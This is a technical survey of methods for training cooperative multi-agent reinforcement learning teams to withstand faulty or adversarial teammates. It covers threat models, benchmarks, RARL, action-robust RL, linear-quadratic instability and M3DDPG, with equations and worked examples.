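# Training cooperative agents to withstand adversarial or Byzantine teammates

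## Cooperative teams and the ways a teammate can deviate

Cooperative multi-agent reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which several agents learn by trial and error to maximise one shared reward. An agent is a program that controls one member of the team, such as a robot, a vehicle or a unit in a game. Its policy is the rule, usually a neural network, that turns what the agent has observed into its next action. *A Survey of Progress on Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Open Environment* (Yuan, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) lists applications including path planning, autonomous driving and voltage control in power grids.

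Cooperative agents are normally trained with teammates that all pursue the shared reward. In deployment, a robot's motor can fail or an intruder can take control of the robot, and the others must then work with a teammate unlike any they trained with. Some researchers train the team against the most harmful actions a teammate could take, or add learned adversaries to it. Others have each agent estimate which teammates are loyal, or smooth the policies so that small disturbances change them less.

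### The team as a decision problem

The standard model of such a team is the decentralised partially observable Markov decision process, or Dec-POMDP. A small battle from the video game StarCraft II, on which Li, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *Byzantine Robust Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning as a Bayesian Game*, tested their method, can illustrate its parts: four marines, each under its own agent, fight three enemy marines under the game's built-in script. Amato (2024), in *An Introduction to Centralized Training for Decentralized Execution*, defines the model by the tuple

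$$\langle I, S, \{A_i\}, T, R, \{O_i\}, O, H, \gamma \rangle$$

- $I$ is the set of agents, here the four marines.
- $S$ is the set of states. A state records the position and health of all seven units.
- $A_i$ is the set of actions open to agent $i$: moving, attacking an enemy within range, stopping. One action from each agent makes a joint action $\mathbf{a}$.
- $T(s,\mathbf{a},s')$ is the probability that joint action $\mathbf{a}$ leads from state $s$ to state $s'$.
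- $R(s,\mathbf{a})$ is the reward, a single number for the whole team.
- $O_i$ is the set of observations agent $i$ can receive, and $O$ gives their probabilities. A marine sees only what lies within its sight range.
- $H$ is the number of steps in an episode, and $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, discounts later rewards. Most papers need only one of the two.

An agent never sees the state directly. It acts on its local history $h_i$, the sequence of its own past actions and observations. Its policy $\pi_i(a_i \mid h_i)$ gives the probability of each action after that history. The goal is to find the joint policy $\pi$ that maximises the expected discounted reward, $J(\pi)=\mathbb{E}[\sum_t \gamma^t r_t]$. Amato notes that policies using only the latest observation can be arbitrarily worse than policies with memory. Memory also helps when a teammate may be disloyal, because the teammate's past behaviour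 is often the only evidence an agent has about it.

### Training together, acting apart

Solving a Dec-POMDP exactly takes time that grows roughly doubly exponentially, so researchers use approximate learning instead, mostly in simulators. In centralised training with decentralised execution, the algorithm may use the full state and every agent's actions during training, because a simulator can supply them. Afterwards, each agent acts only on its own history.

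Much of the extra information goes into a critic, a network that estimates future reward. A critic may output a state value, the reward to expect from the present situation, or a Q-value, the reward to expect after a particular action in that situation. In actor-critic methods the critic guides a separate policy network, the actor. With one critic for the whole team, the parameters of agent $i$'s policy move along the gradient

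$$\mathbb{E}\left[Q^{\pi}(\mathbf{h},\mathbf{a})\,\nabla \log \pi_i(a_i \mid h_i)\right]$$

where $\mathbf{h}$ collects the histories of all agents. The update favours actions that formed part of highly valued joint actions. Two algorithms of this kind recur in work on robustness: MADDPG, designed for continuous actions, and MAPPO, which clips each update so that a policy cannot change too much at once.

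Value decomposition needs no separate actor. Each agent learns its own $Q_i(h_i,a_i)$, and training fits a combination of these to the team's reward. Value decomposition networks (VDN) simply add them:

$$Q(\mathbf{h},\mathbf{a}) \approx \sum_i Q_i(h_i,a_i)$$

QMIX replaces the sum with a mixing network whose weights cannot be negative, so raising one agent's value never lowers the team's. The agents can therefore maximise the estimated team value by each taking their own highest-valued action.

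The drawback is that some team rewards do not fit. One example is the climbing game, a test problem in *Benchmarking Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Cooperative Tasks* (Papoudakis, Schäfer and colleagues, 2020). Two players choose at the same time, and both receive the number in the table.

| | Partner plays 1 | Partner plays 2 | Partner plays 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent plays 1 | 0 | 6 | 5 |
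| Agent plays 2 | −30 | 7 | 0 |
| Agent plays 3 | 11 | −30 | 0 |

If the agent plays 3, the partner's action 1 is worth 41 points more than action 2. If the agent plays 2, it is worth 37 points less. VDN sums the agents' values, so the difference between the partner's two actions must be the same in both cases. QMIX combines the values monotonically, so the order of the two actions cannot reverse. Neither method can therefore represent this game exactly. The table also shows how much one member can affect the team's payoff. If a pair has settled on the best outcome, 11, and the partner switches to action 2, the payoff falls to −30.

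A jointly trained team is fragile because each agent has trained only with competent partners. The Q-value $Q^{\pi}$ averages over futures in which every agent follows $\pi$, so it gives little weight to situations where a partner wanders off or holds its fire. Lee, Kang and colleagues (2026) give much the same explanation in *Interaction-Breaking Adversarial Learning Framework for Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*. When they disabled one or two randomly chosen units in StarCraft battles, the win rates of most methods fell sharply, including those of methods designed for robustness. A teammate that actively sabotages the team can do more damage than one that is disabled. In the four-marine battle, Li, Guo and colleagues observed an adversary move down the map and draw two allies away from the fight, leaving one marine against three opponents.

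Teams can fail even when no teammate deviates. In *Testing for Coordination Failures in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Gross, Betten and Spieker (2026) looked for starting positions from which undisturbed agents fail. They used a large gap between the agents' highest Q-values as a warning sign, because these values should roughly agree when the reward is shared. In most of the configurations they tried, selecting positions by this gap exposed more failures than random or genetic search alone. Poor performance with a deviating teammate may therefore be partly due to coordination that was already weak.

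### Byzantine and adversarial

The term "Byzantine" comes from distributed computing. In *The Byzantine Generals Problem*, Lamport, Shostak and Pease (1982) imagined generals camped around an enemy city who must agree on a plan, although some of them may be traitors. Loyal generals follow the agreed algorithm, while traitors may do anything. Lamport and colleagues proved that with oral messages, the loyal generals can be sure of agreement only if they make up more than two-thirds of the group, so a single traitor can prevent agreement in a group of three.

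That bound concerns agreement over messages and does not carry over to a team acting in a shared world, where the harm comes through the action itself. *Online Security Learning in Cooperative Multi-Agent Systems under Hidden Byzantine Attacks* (Sun and Wang, 2026) points out that screening messages does nothing to undo this harm. Reinforcement learning did adopt the broad assumption that a Byzantine teammate may do anything, through malfunction or malice, and that the others do not know which member it is. An adversarial teammate chooses its actions to lower the team's reward.

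A teammate can be Byzantine, adversarial, or both. A robot whose faulty controller issues random commands can be Byzantine, but it is not adversarial because it has no aim. A saboteur that all its teammates have identified is adversarial but does not pose a Byzantine problem. A hidden saboteur is both, so any guarantee against Byzantine teammates has to cover it.

### Choosing a threat model

A claim that agents are "robust to adversarial teammates" means little without a threat model that specifies which teammates it covers. Papers differ on nearly every part of the threat model.

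Deviating teammates differ most visibly in how they behave. One may act at random, which is the usual way to model a hardware fault. Another may follow a fixed harmful rule, such as always taking the action with the lowest Q-value. That rule takes little computation but depends on good estimates for bad actions, and Lee and colleagues found that against QMIX it often made units just move back and forth. A learned attacker is a policy trained by reinforcement learning to minimise the team's reward. Once the team's policies are frozen, they become part of the attacker's environment, so the attacker faces an ordinary learning problem. Li, Guo and colleagues use this observation to prove that a most harmful attacker exists for any fixed team, although training may not find it.

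An adaptive attacker, which some papers call non-oblivious, learns against the finished, frozen team. Other attackers are fixed in advance, such as a policy trained against one team and then transferred to another. A defence that withstands an earlier attacker may still have a weakness that a new attacker, trained against that defence, would find within a training run.

The attack budget limits how many members may deviate, how often and by how much. Li, Guo and colleagues hand over one member completely for a whole episode. In the four-marine team that is an antagonist ratio of 25 per cent; in a team of 27 it would be under 4 per cent. Li, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *Empirical Study on Robustness and Resilience in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, instead blend a deviating policy $\hat{\pi}$ with the normal one:

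$$\epsilon\hat{\pi}+(1-\epsilon)\pi$$

They set $\epsilon$ to 0.1 when every member deviates and to 0.2 when only one does. If $\epsilon$ is read as the weight in a mixture of policies, 0.2 means that the deviant policy picks the action on about one step in five, far less often than if the teammate deviated at every step. Robustness also doesn't transfer reliably between such settings. In their experiments, policies that withstood action noise on all agents could still fail when observation noise affected only one agent.

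Settings also differ in what each side knows. If the team knows who the deviant is, it can plan around that member. Most work on Byzantine teammates assumes the team lacks this knowledge, and Li, Guo and colleagues model identity as a hidden type, loyal or adversarial, that stays fixed for the episode. In Sun and Wang's setting, a fixed but unknown subset of members can overwrite their part of the team's plan, and the learner also never sees the actions that were actually carried out.

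Sun and Wang also show that a good defence depends on what the attacker knows. If the attacker sees the planned joint action before it responds, some deterministic team policy is optimal, because a random choice gains nothing once the attacker has seen its outcome. The team may need to randomise, however, if the attacker has to commit without seeing the plan. These results assume a central controller, but they are consistent with Li, Guo and colleagues' finding that a robust team may have no deterministic equilibrium when loyal and adversarial members act simultaneously.

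Whatever the choices, the usual goal is a minimax objective,

$$\max_{\pi}\ \min_{\hat{\pi}}\ J(\pi,\hat{\pi})$$

in which the team picks the policy that earns most when the attacker, within its budget, makes its most harmful choice.

### Test environments

Most of the experiments take place in a few simulated worlds. *The StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge* (Samvelyan, Rashid and colleagues, 2019) introduced the best known of these, SMAC, which is built from StarCraft II. It leaves out the game's economy and base-building and keeps only small battles against scripted enemies, with one agent per unit. Maps are named after the armies, so 3s5z pits three Stalkers and five Zealots against the same force, and 5m_vs_6m pits five marines against six. Units can see to a distance of nine and shoot to a distance of six. Winning takes skills such as focused fire, where several units bring down one enemy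 at a time, and kiting, where a unit retreats just fast enough that its pursuer cannot strike. By default the reward counts damage dealt and enemies killed, with a bonus for victory, and papers usually report the share of battles won. A successor, SMACv2, adds more randomness.

In SMAC, the attack action works only on enemies, so a traitor has to harm its team by withholding fire, getting in the way or misleading the others. An agent also cannot tell a teammate that is out of sight from one that is dead, which makes desertion hard to spot.

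In Level-Based Foraging, agents walk about a grid and collect food. Every agent and every food item has a level, and a group can load an item only if its members' levels add up to at least the item's level. *Shared Experience Actor-Critic for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2020) describes a version in which the agents' returns add up to 1 when they have collected all the food. In one variant, each item's level is so high that all the agents must load it together. If one agent refuses, the team gets no reward, however the others are trained.

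The multi-agent particle environments are simpler still, with a handful of points moving on a plane. In Speaker-Listener, one agent must communicate with another, and in Predator-Prey, the learners chase a prey that follows a pretrained policy. Papoudakis and colleagues describe rewards in these tasks as depending heavily on joint actions, so one uncoordinated agent can greatly reduce the team's reward. Researchers usually report average return, since there is no battle to win.

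### The two scores

Every method has to be evaluated on both nominal performance and performance under attack. Nominal performance is the team's reward or win rate when every member is loyal and working, and performance under attack is the same quantity with a deviating member present. The climbing game shows why both measures are needed. Suppose a loyal partner knows the agent's plan and responds as well as it can, while an adversarial one responds as badly as it can. An agent that plays 3 gets a reward of 11 with the loyal partner and −30 with the adversarial one, while an agent that plays 1 gets 6 and 0. The cautious choice, 1, gives the higher average reward only when the chance of an adversary exceeds one in seven.

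In larger tasks, too, a good nominal score is weak evidence of robustness. Across more than 82,000 experiments, Li, Mao and colleagues found that better cooperation correlated with better robustness under mild disturbances, but the correlation weakened as the disturbances grew.

Performance under attack also needs to be compared with the best result still possible, because no policy can fully make up for losing a member. With one traitor, the battle of four marines against three becomes three against three, and Li, Guo and colleagues give 20 as the highest reward a team can reach there under attack. They attacked each of the four positions with five random seeds, for twenty attacks in all. Covering every position is useful because a team may depend far more on one member than on another.

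Even so, a team's score against a particular attacker is only an upper limit on its score against the worst one. Sun and Wang make this precise with two one-step problems that produce identical observations under the same mild attack but differ in how much harm a stronger attack could do. No learner can tell the problems apart from those observations, and in at least one of them its shortfall against the best worst-case guarantee grows in proportion to the number of episodes, with no sign of this in the rewards it receives.

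## Training a single agent against a learned disturber

Methods for training agents to withstand a hostile teammate borrow much of their structure from work on training a single robot in a slightly inaccurate simulator. *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (Pinto, Davidson and colleagues, 2017) starts from the control theory idea that an error in the model acts on the robot like an extra force. For example, if the real floor is rougher than the simulated one, the robot's feet meet drag that was absent in training. Since nobody can list all such errors in advance, the method, called RARL, trains a second policy to push the robot where it would do the most harm.

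### The game and its training loop

The agent to be made robust is the protagonist, with policy $\mu$. The second policy, $\nu$, belongs to an adversary, here called the disturber. At each step both see the full state $s_t$. The protagonist chooses its motor commands $a^1_t$, the disturber chooses its forces $a^2_t$, and whatever reward the protagonist receives, the disturber receives the negative of it. The objective is

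$$\max_{\mu}\ \min_{\nu}\ R(\mu,\nu), \qquad R(\mu,\nu)=\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} r(s_t,a^1_t,a^2_t)\right]$$

At an equilibrium of this zero-sum game, neither side can gain by changing its policy alone. Exact solution methods become far too slow with large action spaces, so RARL approaches the equilibrium by alternating:

1. Both policies start from random parameters.
2. With the disturber frozen, the two play a batch of episodes and the protagonist's parameters move to raise $R$. This repeats for a set number of rounds.
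3. With the protagonist frozen, they play new episodes and the disturber's parameters move to lower $R$.
4. Steps 2 and 3 repeat until the iterations run out.

Each half is therefore an ordinary single-agent problem, which Pinto and colleagues solved with TRPO, an algorithm that limits how far one update can move a policy. They did not use a fixed disturber because the protagonist could overfit to it. Random forces would rarely produce the worst cases. The maximum force is the attack budget. When it is zero, the method reduces to normal training, and as it rises, the protagonist trains on an increasingly bad subset of its possible episodes.

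The tests used five tasks in the physics simulator MuJoCo, with 50 training runs per task. The table gives the reward of the best policy from each method when no disturber is present.

| Task | Where the disturber pushes | TRPO alone | RARL |
|---|---|---|---|
| InvertedPendulum (pole on a cart) | Centre of the pole | 1000 | 1000 |
| HalfCheetah (two-legged runner) | Torso and both feet | 5093 ± 44 | 5444 ± 97 |
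| Swimmer (three-link swimmer) | Centre of the body | 358 ± 2.4 | 354 ± 1.5 |
| Hopper (one-legged jumper) | Foot | 3614 ± 2.2 | 3590 ± 7.4 |
| Walker2d (two-legged walker) | Both feet | 5418 ± 87 | 5854 ± 159 |

Pinto and colleagues concluded that RARL beats the baseline even when no disturber is present. This is true of the mean over all 50 runs, which was higher on the four harder tasks. RARL's best policy scored 7 to 8 per cent higher than the baseline's on two tasks, about 1 per cent lower on two, and the same on one. On Swimmer and Hopper, then, RARL helped by producing fewer poor runs, not a better best policy.

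When tested against an adaptive attacker after training, RARL's policies kept more of their reward than the baseline's, and they also coped better with changed mass and friction. The disturbers learned some fairly subtle attacks. For example, when the cart was moving fast under an upright pole, the disturber pushed the pole in the direction of travel, so the cart had to speed up even more to stay under it. The cart could have countered a push the other way by braking.

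A re-test gave more mixed results. *Robust Reinforcement Learning using Adversarial Populations* (Vinitsky, Du and colleagues, 2020) compared training with one disturber against training with none on Hopper, HalfCheetah and Ant, a four-legged robot. It used PPO, the single-agent algorithm behind MAPPO. Over a range of masses and frictions, the disturber changed average reward by −7.4, −1.2 and +0.2 per cent respectively. In separate tests that altered the friction of individual body parts, the changes were +93, +1.3 and +10 per cent. This disturber added its output to the robot's motor commands, whereas Pinto and colleagues had picked the points of attack by hand. Vinitsky and colleagues suspect that this explains the difference in results. If so, some of RARL's success came from the designer's knowledge of where each robot is weak.

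### Taking over the agent's own actions

Tessler, Efroni and Mannor (2019), in *Action Robust Reinforcement Learning and Applications in Continuous Control*, did away with the choice of forces. Their adversary interferes with the action itself, and a single number, $\alpha$, sets how much. In the probabilistic version, the adversary's policy $\bar\pi$ replaces the agent's action with probability $\alpha$:

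$$\pi^{\text{mix}}(a\mid s)=(1-\alpha)\,\pi(a\mid s)+\alpha\,\bar\pi(a\mid s)$$

This resembles a sudden shove. In the noisy version both act at every step, and the robot carries out a weighted average of the agent's action $b$ and the adversary's action $\bar b$:

$$a=(1-\alpha)\,b+\alpha\,\bar b$$

The effect is closer to a constant drag, such as extra weight.

A small example shows how $\alpha$ sets the degree of pessimism in the probabilistic version. A robot can take a short path worth 10, with three steps along a cliff edge, or a detour worth 8 on which no wrong move matters. A fall is worth 0. The adversary needs only one turn at the edge to send the robot over, so the short path is worth

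$$10\,(1-\alpha)^3$$

That is 8.6 at $\alpha=0.05$ and 7.3 at $\alpha=0.1$. The detour becomes the better choice at about $\alpha=0.07$. With ten steps along the edge, the switch would come at about 0.02, because the risk compounds. If the replacement action is instead random, one direction in four leads over the edge, and the other slips do not reduce the reward, the short path is worth $10(1-\alpha/4)^3$ and stays the better choice until $\alpha$ reaches about 0.29. Training against a malicious override therefore produces a much more cautious robot than training against random faults of the same frequency.

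In the noisy version, the limit applies to each action. If commands run from −1 to 1 and $\alpha$ is 0.1, a full forward command of 1 becomes 0.8 at worst. However, the agent can easily cancel an adversary that always pushes backwards by adding about 0.11 to its forward command.

The two versions also differ in whether the agent may need to randomise. In the probabilistic version, only one side acts at each step, and Tessler and colleagues proved that some deterministic policy is optimal. In the noisy version, the outcome depends on both actions together, so the agent may have to randomise. They also proved that an iterative algorithm for the probabilistic version converges. Each round finds the agent's best policy against the current adversary, then moves the adversary a fraction $\eta$ of the way towards its most harmful one-step reply. This multiplies the distance to the equilibrium value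 by at most $1-\eta+\gamma\eta$. The proof assumes exact computation, and they describe their neural-network version as a heuristic.

That version adapts DDPG, the single-agent forerunner of MADDPG. On Hopper, with body masses not seen in training, the probabilistic version did best with $\alpha$ between 0.1 and 0.15. The noisy version showed no clear pattern, and small changes in settings could drastically change its results. With settings chosen on Hopper, both versions beat plain DDPG on most other tasks, including when nothing disturbed the robot.

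Part of this gain may have little to do with training against an adversary. When Tessler and colleagues collected the training data without interference but kept the robust update, the noisy version retained most of its improvement, possibly because the update acts as regularisation. The probabilistic version needed both the robust update and the interference.

### Disturbers that are too strong

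On InvertedPendulum, the probabilistic version did worse than ordinary training. One explanation Tessler and colleagues offer is that the adversary was strong enough to stop the agent from learning to balance the pole. Pinto and colleagues had warned of the same problem. Zhai, Luo and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning with Dissipation Inequation Constraint*, add that in systems hard to stabilise, a powerful adversary is easier to learn than a stable controller. The adversary then improves faster than the agent early in training, and the agent experiences little except failure.

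Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning with Risk Sensitivity and Critic Consistency Regularization*, show what this looks like in a walking robot. Under plain adversarial training, the states it visited were skewed towards a low torso and almost no forward speed. Their method, RACER, changes the disturber's reward to

$$r_a=-\left(r_p+R(s)\right)$$

where $r_p$ is the protagonist's reward and $R(s)$ here is a risk score that grows as height, speed and similar quantities leave a safe range. Keeping the robot on the brink of a fall now costs the disturber reward. On the walking task, weakening the attacks in risky states gave higher and steadier returns than ignoring risk, while strengthening them there destabilised training.

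### Cycling

Training against a disturber of moderate strength can still fail to make an agent robust. Vinitsky and colleagues give the example of a robot walking east in a wind that the disturber controls. If the wind always blows from the north, the robot learns to lean north. When the disturber switches to a south wind, the robot learns to lean south instead, but it never learns a careful walk that could withstand strong wind from either side. Players who keep switching to the best reply in games such as rock-paper-scissors can also cycle forever. The equilibrium in these games is a random mixture of strategies, which standard policy networks represent poorly. Adding Gaussian noise to the disturber's output doesn't help much, because gusts that vary at every step cancel out on average.

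They tested for this by swapping disturbers between training runs. Each protagonist earned a high reward against its own disturber but did very badly against disturbers from other random seeds, even though all the disturbers had the same attack budget. Protagonists trained against a population of three disturbers still did well under the same swaps. A high reward at the end of adversarial training may therefore mean only that the protagonist has learned to handle one particular opponent.

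### Instability in linear-quadratic systems

Zhang, Hu and Başar (2020), in *On the Stability and Convergence of Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, found that alternating updates can fail even in linear-quadratic systems, among the simplest in control theory. In one dimension, the state $x$ follows

$$x_{t+1}=Ax_t+Bu_t+Cw_t$$

where $u$ is the protagonist's control and $w$ the disturbance. The protagonist minimises, and the disturber maximises, the sum over time of $Qx^2+R_u u^2-R_w w^2$. The last term charges the disturber for the force it uses. Both follow linear rules, $u=-Kx$ and $w=-Lx$, so each step multiplies the state by $A-BK-CL$. The system is stable only if this factor lies between −1 and 1.

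Their example has $A=2.7$, $B=-0.45$, $C=-0.15$, $Q=R_u=1$ and $R_w=2.0736$. An equilibrium exists at about $K=-5.50$ and $L=0.88$, where the factor is 0.36, well below 1. If training starts from $K=-4.6$ with no disturbance, the factor is 0.63 and the system looks safe. But the disturber has no finite best reply to this $K$. Its payoff keeps growing as $L$ rises, and the system becomes unstable at about $L=2.5$. *Performance-Robustness Tradeoffs in Adversarially Robust Linear-Quadratic Control* (2022) derives a similar threshold, beyond which the adversary may apply arbitrarily large perturbations.

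Starting from $K=-6.6$ avoids this trap, and the disturber settles on a best reply of $L=-2.56$. When Zhang and colleagues then froze that reply and updated the protagonist, the system again headed for instability. This happens because the disturber is penalized for force, and the frozen disturber's force grows in proportion to the state, so the protagonist can lower its own net cost without limit by letting the state grow. The two agents therefore move away from an existing equilibrium even though each improves against a frozen opponent.

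The remedy is to recompute the disturber's best reply after every small step of the protagonist, and to start from a $K$ that keeps the system stable both without disturbances and under the worst one. Zhang and colleagues proved that training then converges to the equilibrium, with an error that shrinks in proportion to one over the number of steps. To find such a start, they first adjust $K$ until the system no longer amplifies disturbances, as measured by the $H_\infty$ norm. After this preparation, even simple one-step alternation converged from $K=-4.6$. *Robust policy iteration for continuous-time stochastic $H_\infty$ control problem with unknown dynamics* (Sun and Jia, 2024) extends the theory to noisy systems with unknown dynamics, where its algorithm ends up near the equilibrium if the error in each iteration stays small. Both results concern linear systems, so they offer no guarantee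 for neural-network policies.

### Recent practice

*Adversarial Reinforcement Learning for Robust Control of Fixed-Wing Aircraft under Model Uncertainty* (2025) still alternates between training the two policies, much as the original 2017 scheme did, but uses PPO in place of TRPO. Other researchers restrain the disturber. QARL, from *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning via Bounded Rationality Curricula* (2023), starts with a disturber that chooses its attacks imperfectly and makes it more rational as training goes on. *Robust Reinforcement Learning as a Stackelberg Game* (2022) has the protagonist move first and gives the disturber a blended objective so that the task stays solvable.

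In *UACER*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) stabilize the critic without changing the disturber's objective. They train several critics in parallel and use their average plus a bonus for disagreement that fades during training. They still cap the disturber's force separately for each task to prevent collapse. Against an adaptive attacker, UACER scored 342 to RARL's 258 on the walking task and 97 to 14 on a hopping task. RACER, the newer method, scored 300 on the same walking task with an identical RARL baseline, so UACER remains ahead there.

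The UACER experiments also suggest that instability has sources other than the disturber. Wu and colleagues measured how far performance dropped between successive evaluations. RARL's average drop was larger than ordinary training's on two tasks and smaller on the other two.

### When the adversary is a teammate

All these disturbers act on the protagonist's own body, by pushing its limbs or altering its motor commands. A hostile teammate can act only through its own body, but the team also loses the work it would have done. The attack budget is also concentrated in one member. In the terms of Tessler and colleagues, the traitor has $\alpha=1$ and the rest of the team has $\alpha=0$, rather than a small $\alpha$ for everyone.

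A traitorous teammate also has different information from a learned disturber. RARL's disturber sees the full state, and the disturbers used by Vinitsky and colleagues see whatever the protagonist sees. A teammate has only its local history, so it may not know when sabotage would do the most damage. An attacker trained on the full state can therefore be stronger than any real traitor.

The protagonist in these games never has to work out who is attacking it. Vinitsky and colleagues note that their agents have no memory and so cannot identify which disturber they face. Loyal team members may need to identify their attacker while continuing with the task. Zhang, Sun and colleagues address a related problem in *Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Model Uncertainty*, where an agent may not know the other agents' reward functions accurately. This error is largest with a traitor, whose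 reward is the negative of the one its teammates assume. M3DDPG, an early multi-agent descendant of this work, avoids the need to identify the attacker by having each agent prepare for harmful actions from all the others.

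## Worst-case teammate actions in multi-agent actor-critic training

M3DDPG (minimax multi-agent deep deterministic policy gradient) estimates the other agents' most harmful actions as part of the training computation, so it doesn't require training a separate attacker. It changes an earlier algorithm, MADDPG, in two places.

### The centralised critic of MADDPG

*Multi-Agent Actor-Critic for Mixed Cooperative-Competitive Environments* (2017) introduced MADDPG for training several agents at once. If an agent treats the others as part of its environment, that environment changes whenever they update their policies, and old experience becomes misleading. MADDPG therefore gives each agent $i$ a critic $Q_i(x,a_1,\dots,a_N)$ that takes every agent's action as input, along with state information $x$, such as all the agents' observations. Given the state and all the actions, the next state doesn't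 depend on which policies chose those actions, so a recorded step remains valid after the policies change.

Each policy $\mu_i$ turns the agent's own observation $o_i$ into one continuous action, such as a force. The critic is a smooth function of that action, so training can calculate which small change to it would raise the predicted reward. The policy's parameters $\theta_i$ move along

$$\mathbb{E}_{x,\mathbf{a}\sim D}\left[\nabla_{\theta_i}\mu_i(o_i)\,\nabla_{a_i}Q_i(x,a_1,\dots,a_N)\big|_{a_i=\mu_i(o_i)}\right]$$

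where $D$ is the replay buffer, a store of past steps. The critic itself learns to match the target

$$y=r_i+\gamma\,Q'_i(x',a'_1,\dots,a'_N),\qquad a'_j=\mu'_j(o'_j)$$

which adds the reward just received to a discounted estimate of what follows. $Q'_i$ and $\mu'_j$ are slowly updated copies of the networks that keep the target steady. Each agent has its own reward $r_i$, so the algorithm can train teammates, opponents or a mixture. In a fully cooperative team all the $r_i$ are equal.

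The weakness lies in the last equation, where every other agent is assumed to follow its current policy from the next step onwards.

### The minimum over everyone else's actions

Li, Wu and colleagues (2019), in *Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Minimax Deep Deterministic Policy Gradient*, dropped that assumption. Their critic estimates a pessimistic value, defined by

$$Q_{M,i}(s,\mathbf{a})=r_i(s,\mathbf{a})+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{s'}\left[\min_{a'_{j\neq i}}Q_{M,i}(s',a'_1,\dots,a'_N)\big|_{a'_i=\mu_i(s')}\right]$$

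The left-hand side is the value of the current actions, whatever they are. The pessimism starts at the next step and, because the definition is recursive, continues at every later step.

The algorithm takes the minimum over the other agents' actions in two places. The critic's target uses their most harmful next actions instead of the ones their policies would choose, and the actor update replaces their recorded actions with the most harmful current ones before computing the gradient. Both changes are needed, because an agent trained with only the first would still choose its current action as if its partners were well-behaved, while one trained with only the second would prepare for a single harmful step followed by normal behaviour.

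This definition can be more cautious than necessary in two ways. First, it takes the minimum after the agent's own action is fixed, as if the attacker saw that action before responding, whereas a traitorous teammate acts at the same time as everyone else. Second, it picks a new worst case at every step, which fits a saboteur that can change tactics but not a lasting fault such as a jammed wheel. *Max-Min Off-Policy Actor-Critic Method Focusing on Worst-Case Robustness to Model Misspecification* (2022) points out that M3DDPG therefore assumes a threat that varies over time, which makes its policy more conservative than necessary when the disturbance is constant.

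### One gradient step in place of the minimum

Finding the true minimum means searching a continuous space of joint actions through a neural network, for every sample in every update. Li, Wu and colleagues considered running gradient descent to convergence each time and judged it too slow. They took a shortcut from the training of image classifiers, which treats the network as a straight line near the current input. One step down the slope then stands in for the whole search:

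$$\hat\epsilon_j=-\alpha\,\nabla_{a_j}Q_{M,i}(x,a_1,\dots,a_N),\qquad j\neq i$$

The coefficient $\alpha$ sets the size of the step. Training then runs as follows:

1. All agents act on their current policies plus exploration noise, and the step goes into the replay buffer.
2. For each agent $i$, the algorithm draws a batch of past steps.
3. It computes everyone's next actions from the slow copies of the policies, shifts those of the other agents by their $\hat\epsilon'_j$, and forms the target $y$.
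4. It moves the critic towards $y$.
5. It shifts the other agents' recorded current actions by $\hat\epsilon_j$, inserts agent $i$'s own action, and moves the policy in the direction that raises the critic's value.
6. Once every agent has had its turn, the slow copies move a little towards the new networks.

The team never executes the shifted actions in the environment, so it doesn't encounter the situations a saboteur would create, such as a battle in which one marine has deserted, unless ordinary exploration happens to lead there. Otherwise, the critic's predictions about those situations are extrapolations.

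A game with two agents and one step shows what the gradient step can and cannot find. Each agent picks a number, and the shared reward is highest when the numbers add up to 1:

$$Q=-(a_1+a_2-1)^2$$

Suppose agent 1 is learning, with $a_1=0.5$ and $a_2=0.7$. The sum is 0.2 too high, so $Q=-0.04$. The slope with respect to $a_2$ is $-2(0.2)=-0.4$. With $\alpha=0.5$, the shift is $+0.2$, which moves $a_2$ to 0.9 and lowers $Q$ to −0.16. The gradient then pushes agent 1 to lower $a_1$ twice as strongly as it would under MADDPG.

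At the joint optimum, say $a_1=a_2=0.5$, the slope is zero, so the shift is also zero and the update is identical to MADDPG's. But a teammate that moved by 0.2 in either direction would reduce the team's reward by 0.04. This matters if agent 1 could instead get a guaranteed reward of −0.02 by working alone. An agent preparing for shifts of 0.2 should take that option, but M3DDPG assigns the joint task a value of 0 and stays with it.

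This blind spot matters more for cooperative teams than for zero-sum games. Loyal teammates are trained to choose actions that maximise the shared value, and at such a maximum the slope is zero unless the action is at the edge of its range. In a zero-sum game, a zero slope at the opponent's best action is less of a problem, because the opponent is minimising the value and that action is already harmful. In practice, exploration noise keeps recorded actions slightly away from the optimum, so the shift is rarely exactly zero, but it shrinks as the team improves.

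The step can also move away from the worst action. If actions in the example range from −1 to 1, following the slope down from $a_2=0.7$ leads at most to $a_2=1$, where $Q=-0.25$, but the worst action is $a_2=-1$, where $Q=-2.25$. More steps would not help, because they all lead towards 1. Li, Wu and colleagues acknowledge that their agents explore only the "locally worst situation" and may behave poorly against opponents with drastically different strategies.

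### Choosing the step size

With $\alpha=0$, the method is MADDPG. A small $\alpha$ keeps the linear approximation accurate, but the resulting policy may be far from the minimax one. A large $\alpha$ shifts the action beyond the range where the approximation holds, and agents may fail to learn at all. In the example, $\alpha=5$ would move $a_2$ from 0.7 to 2.7, an action that the teammate cannot take and that the critic has never trained on.

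A fixed $\alpha$ also caused unstable training because the size of the gradient changes over time. Li, Wu and colleagues therefore divide the gradient by its own length:

$$\hat\epsilon_j=-\alpha_j\,\frac{g}{\lVert g\rVert},\qquad g=\nabla_{a_j}Q_{M,i}$$

This largely removes the blind spot in the example. With $\alpha_j=0.2$ and a teammate at 0.501, just beside the optimum, the shift is 0.2 and the predicted loss is about 0.04. Training remained unstable in some harder environments, and they suspect this was because even a small fixed shift can overwhelm a small action. Their second variant therefore multiplies the shift by the length of the action, $\lVert a_j\rVert$. A teammate whose recorded action is zero then gets no shift, so the agent does not prepare for an idle teammate suddenly doing something harmful.

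They chose $\alpha$ from 0.1, 0.01 and 0.001. They write that, ideally, only competitors need perturbing in a mixed game, but they found that also perturbing collaborators, by a smaller amount, improved the policies further.

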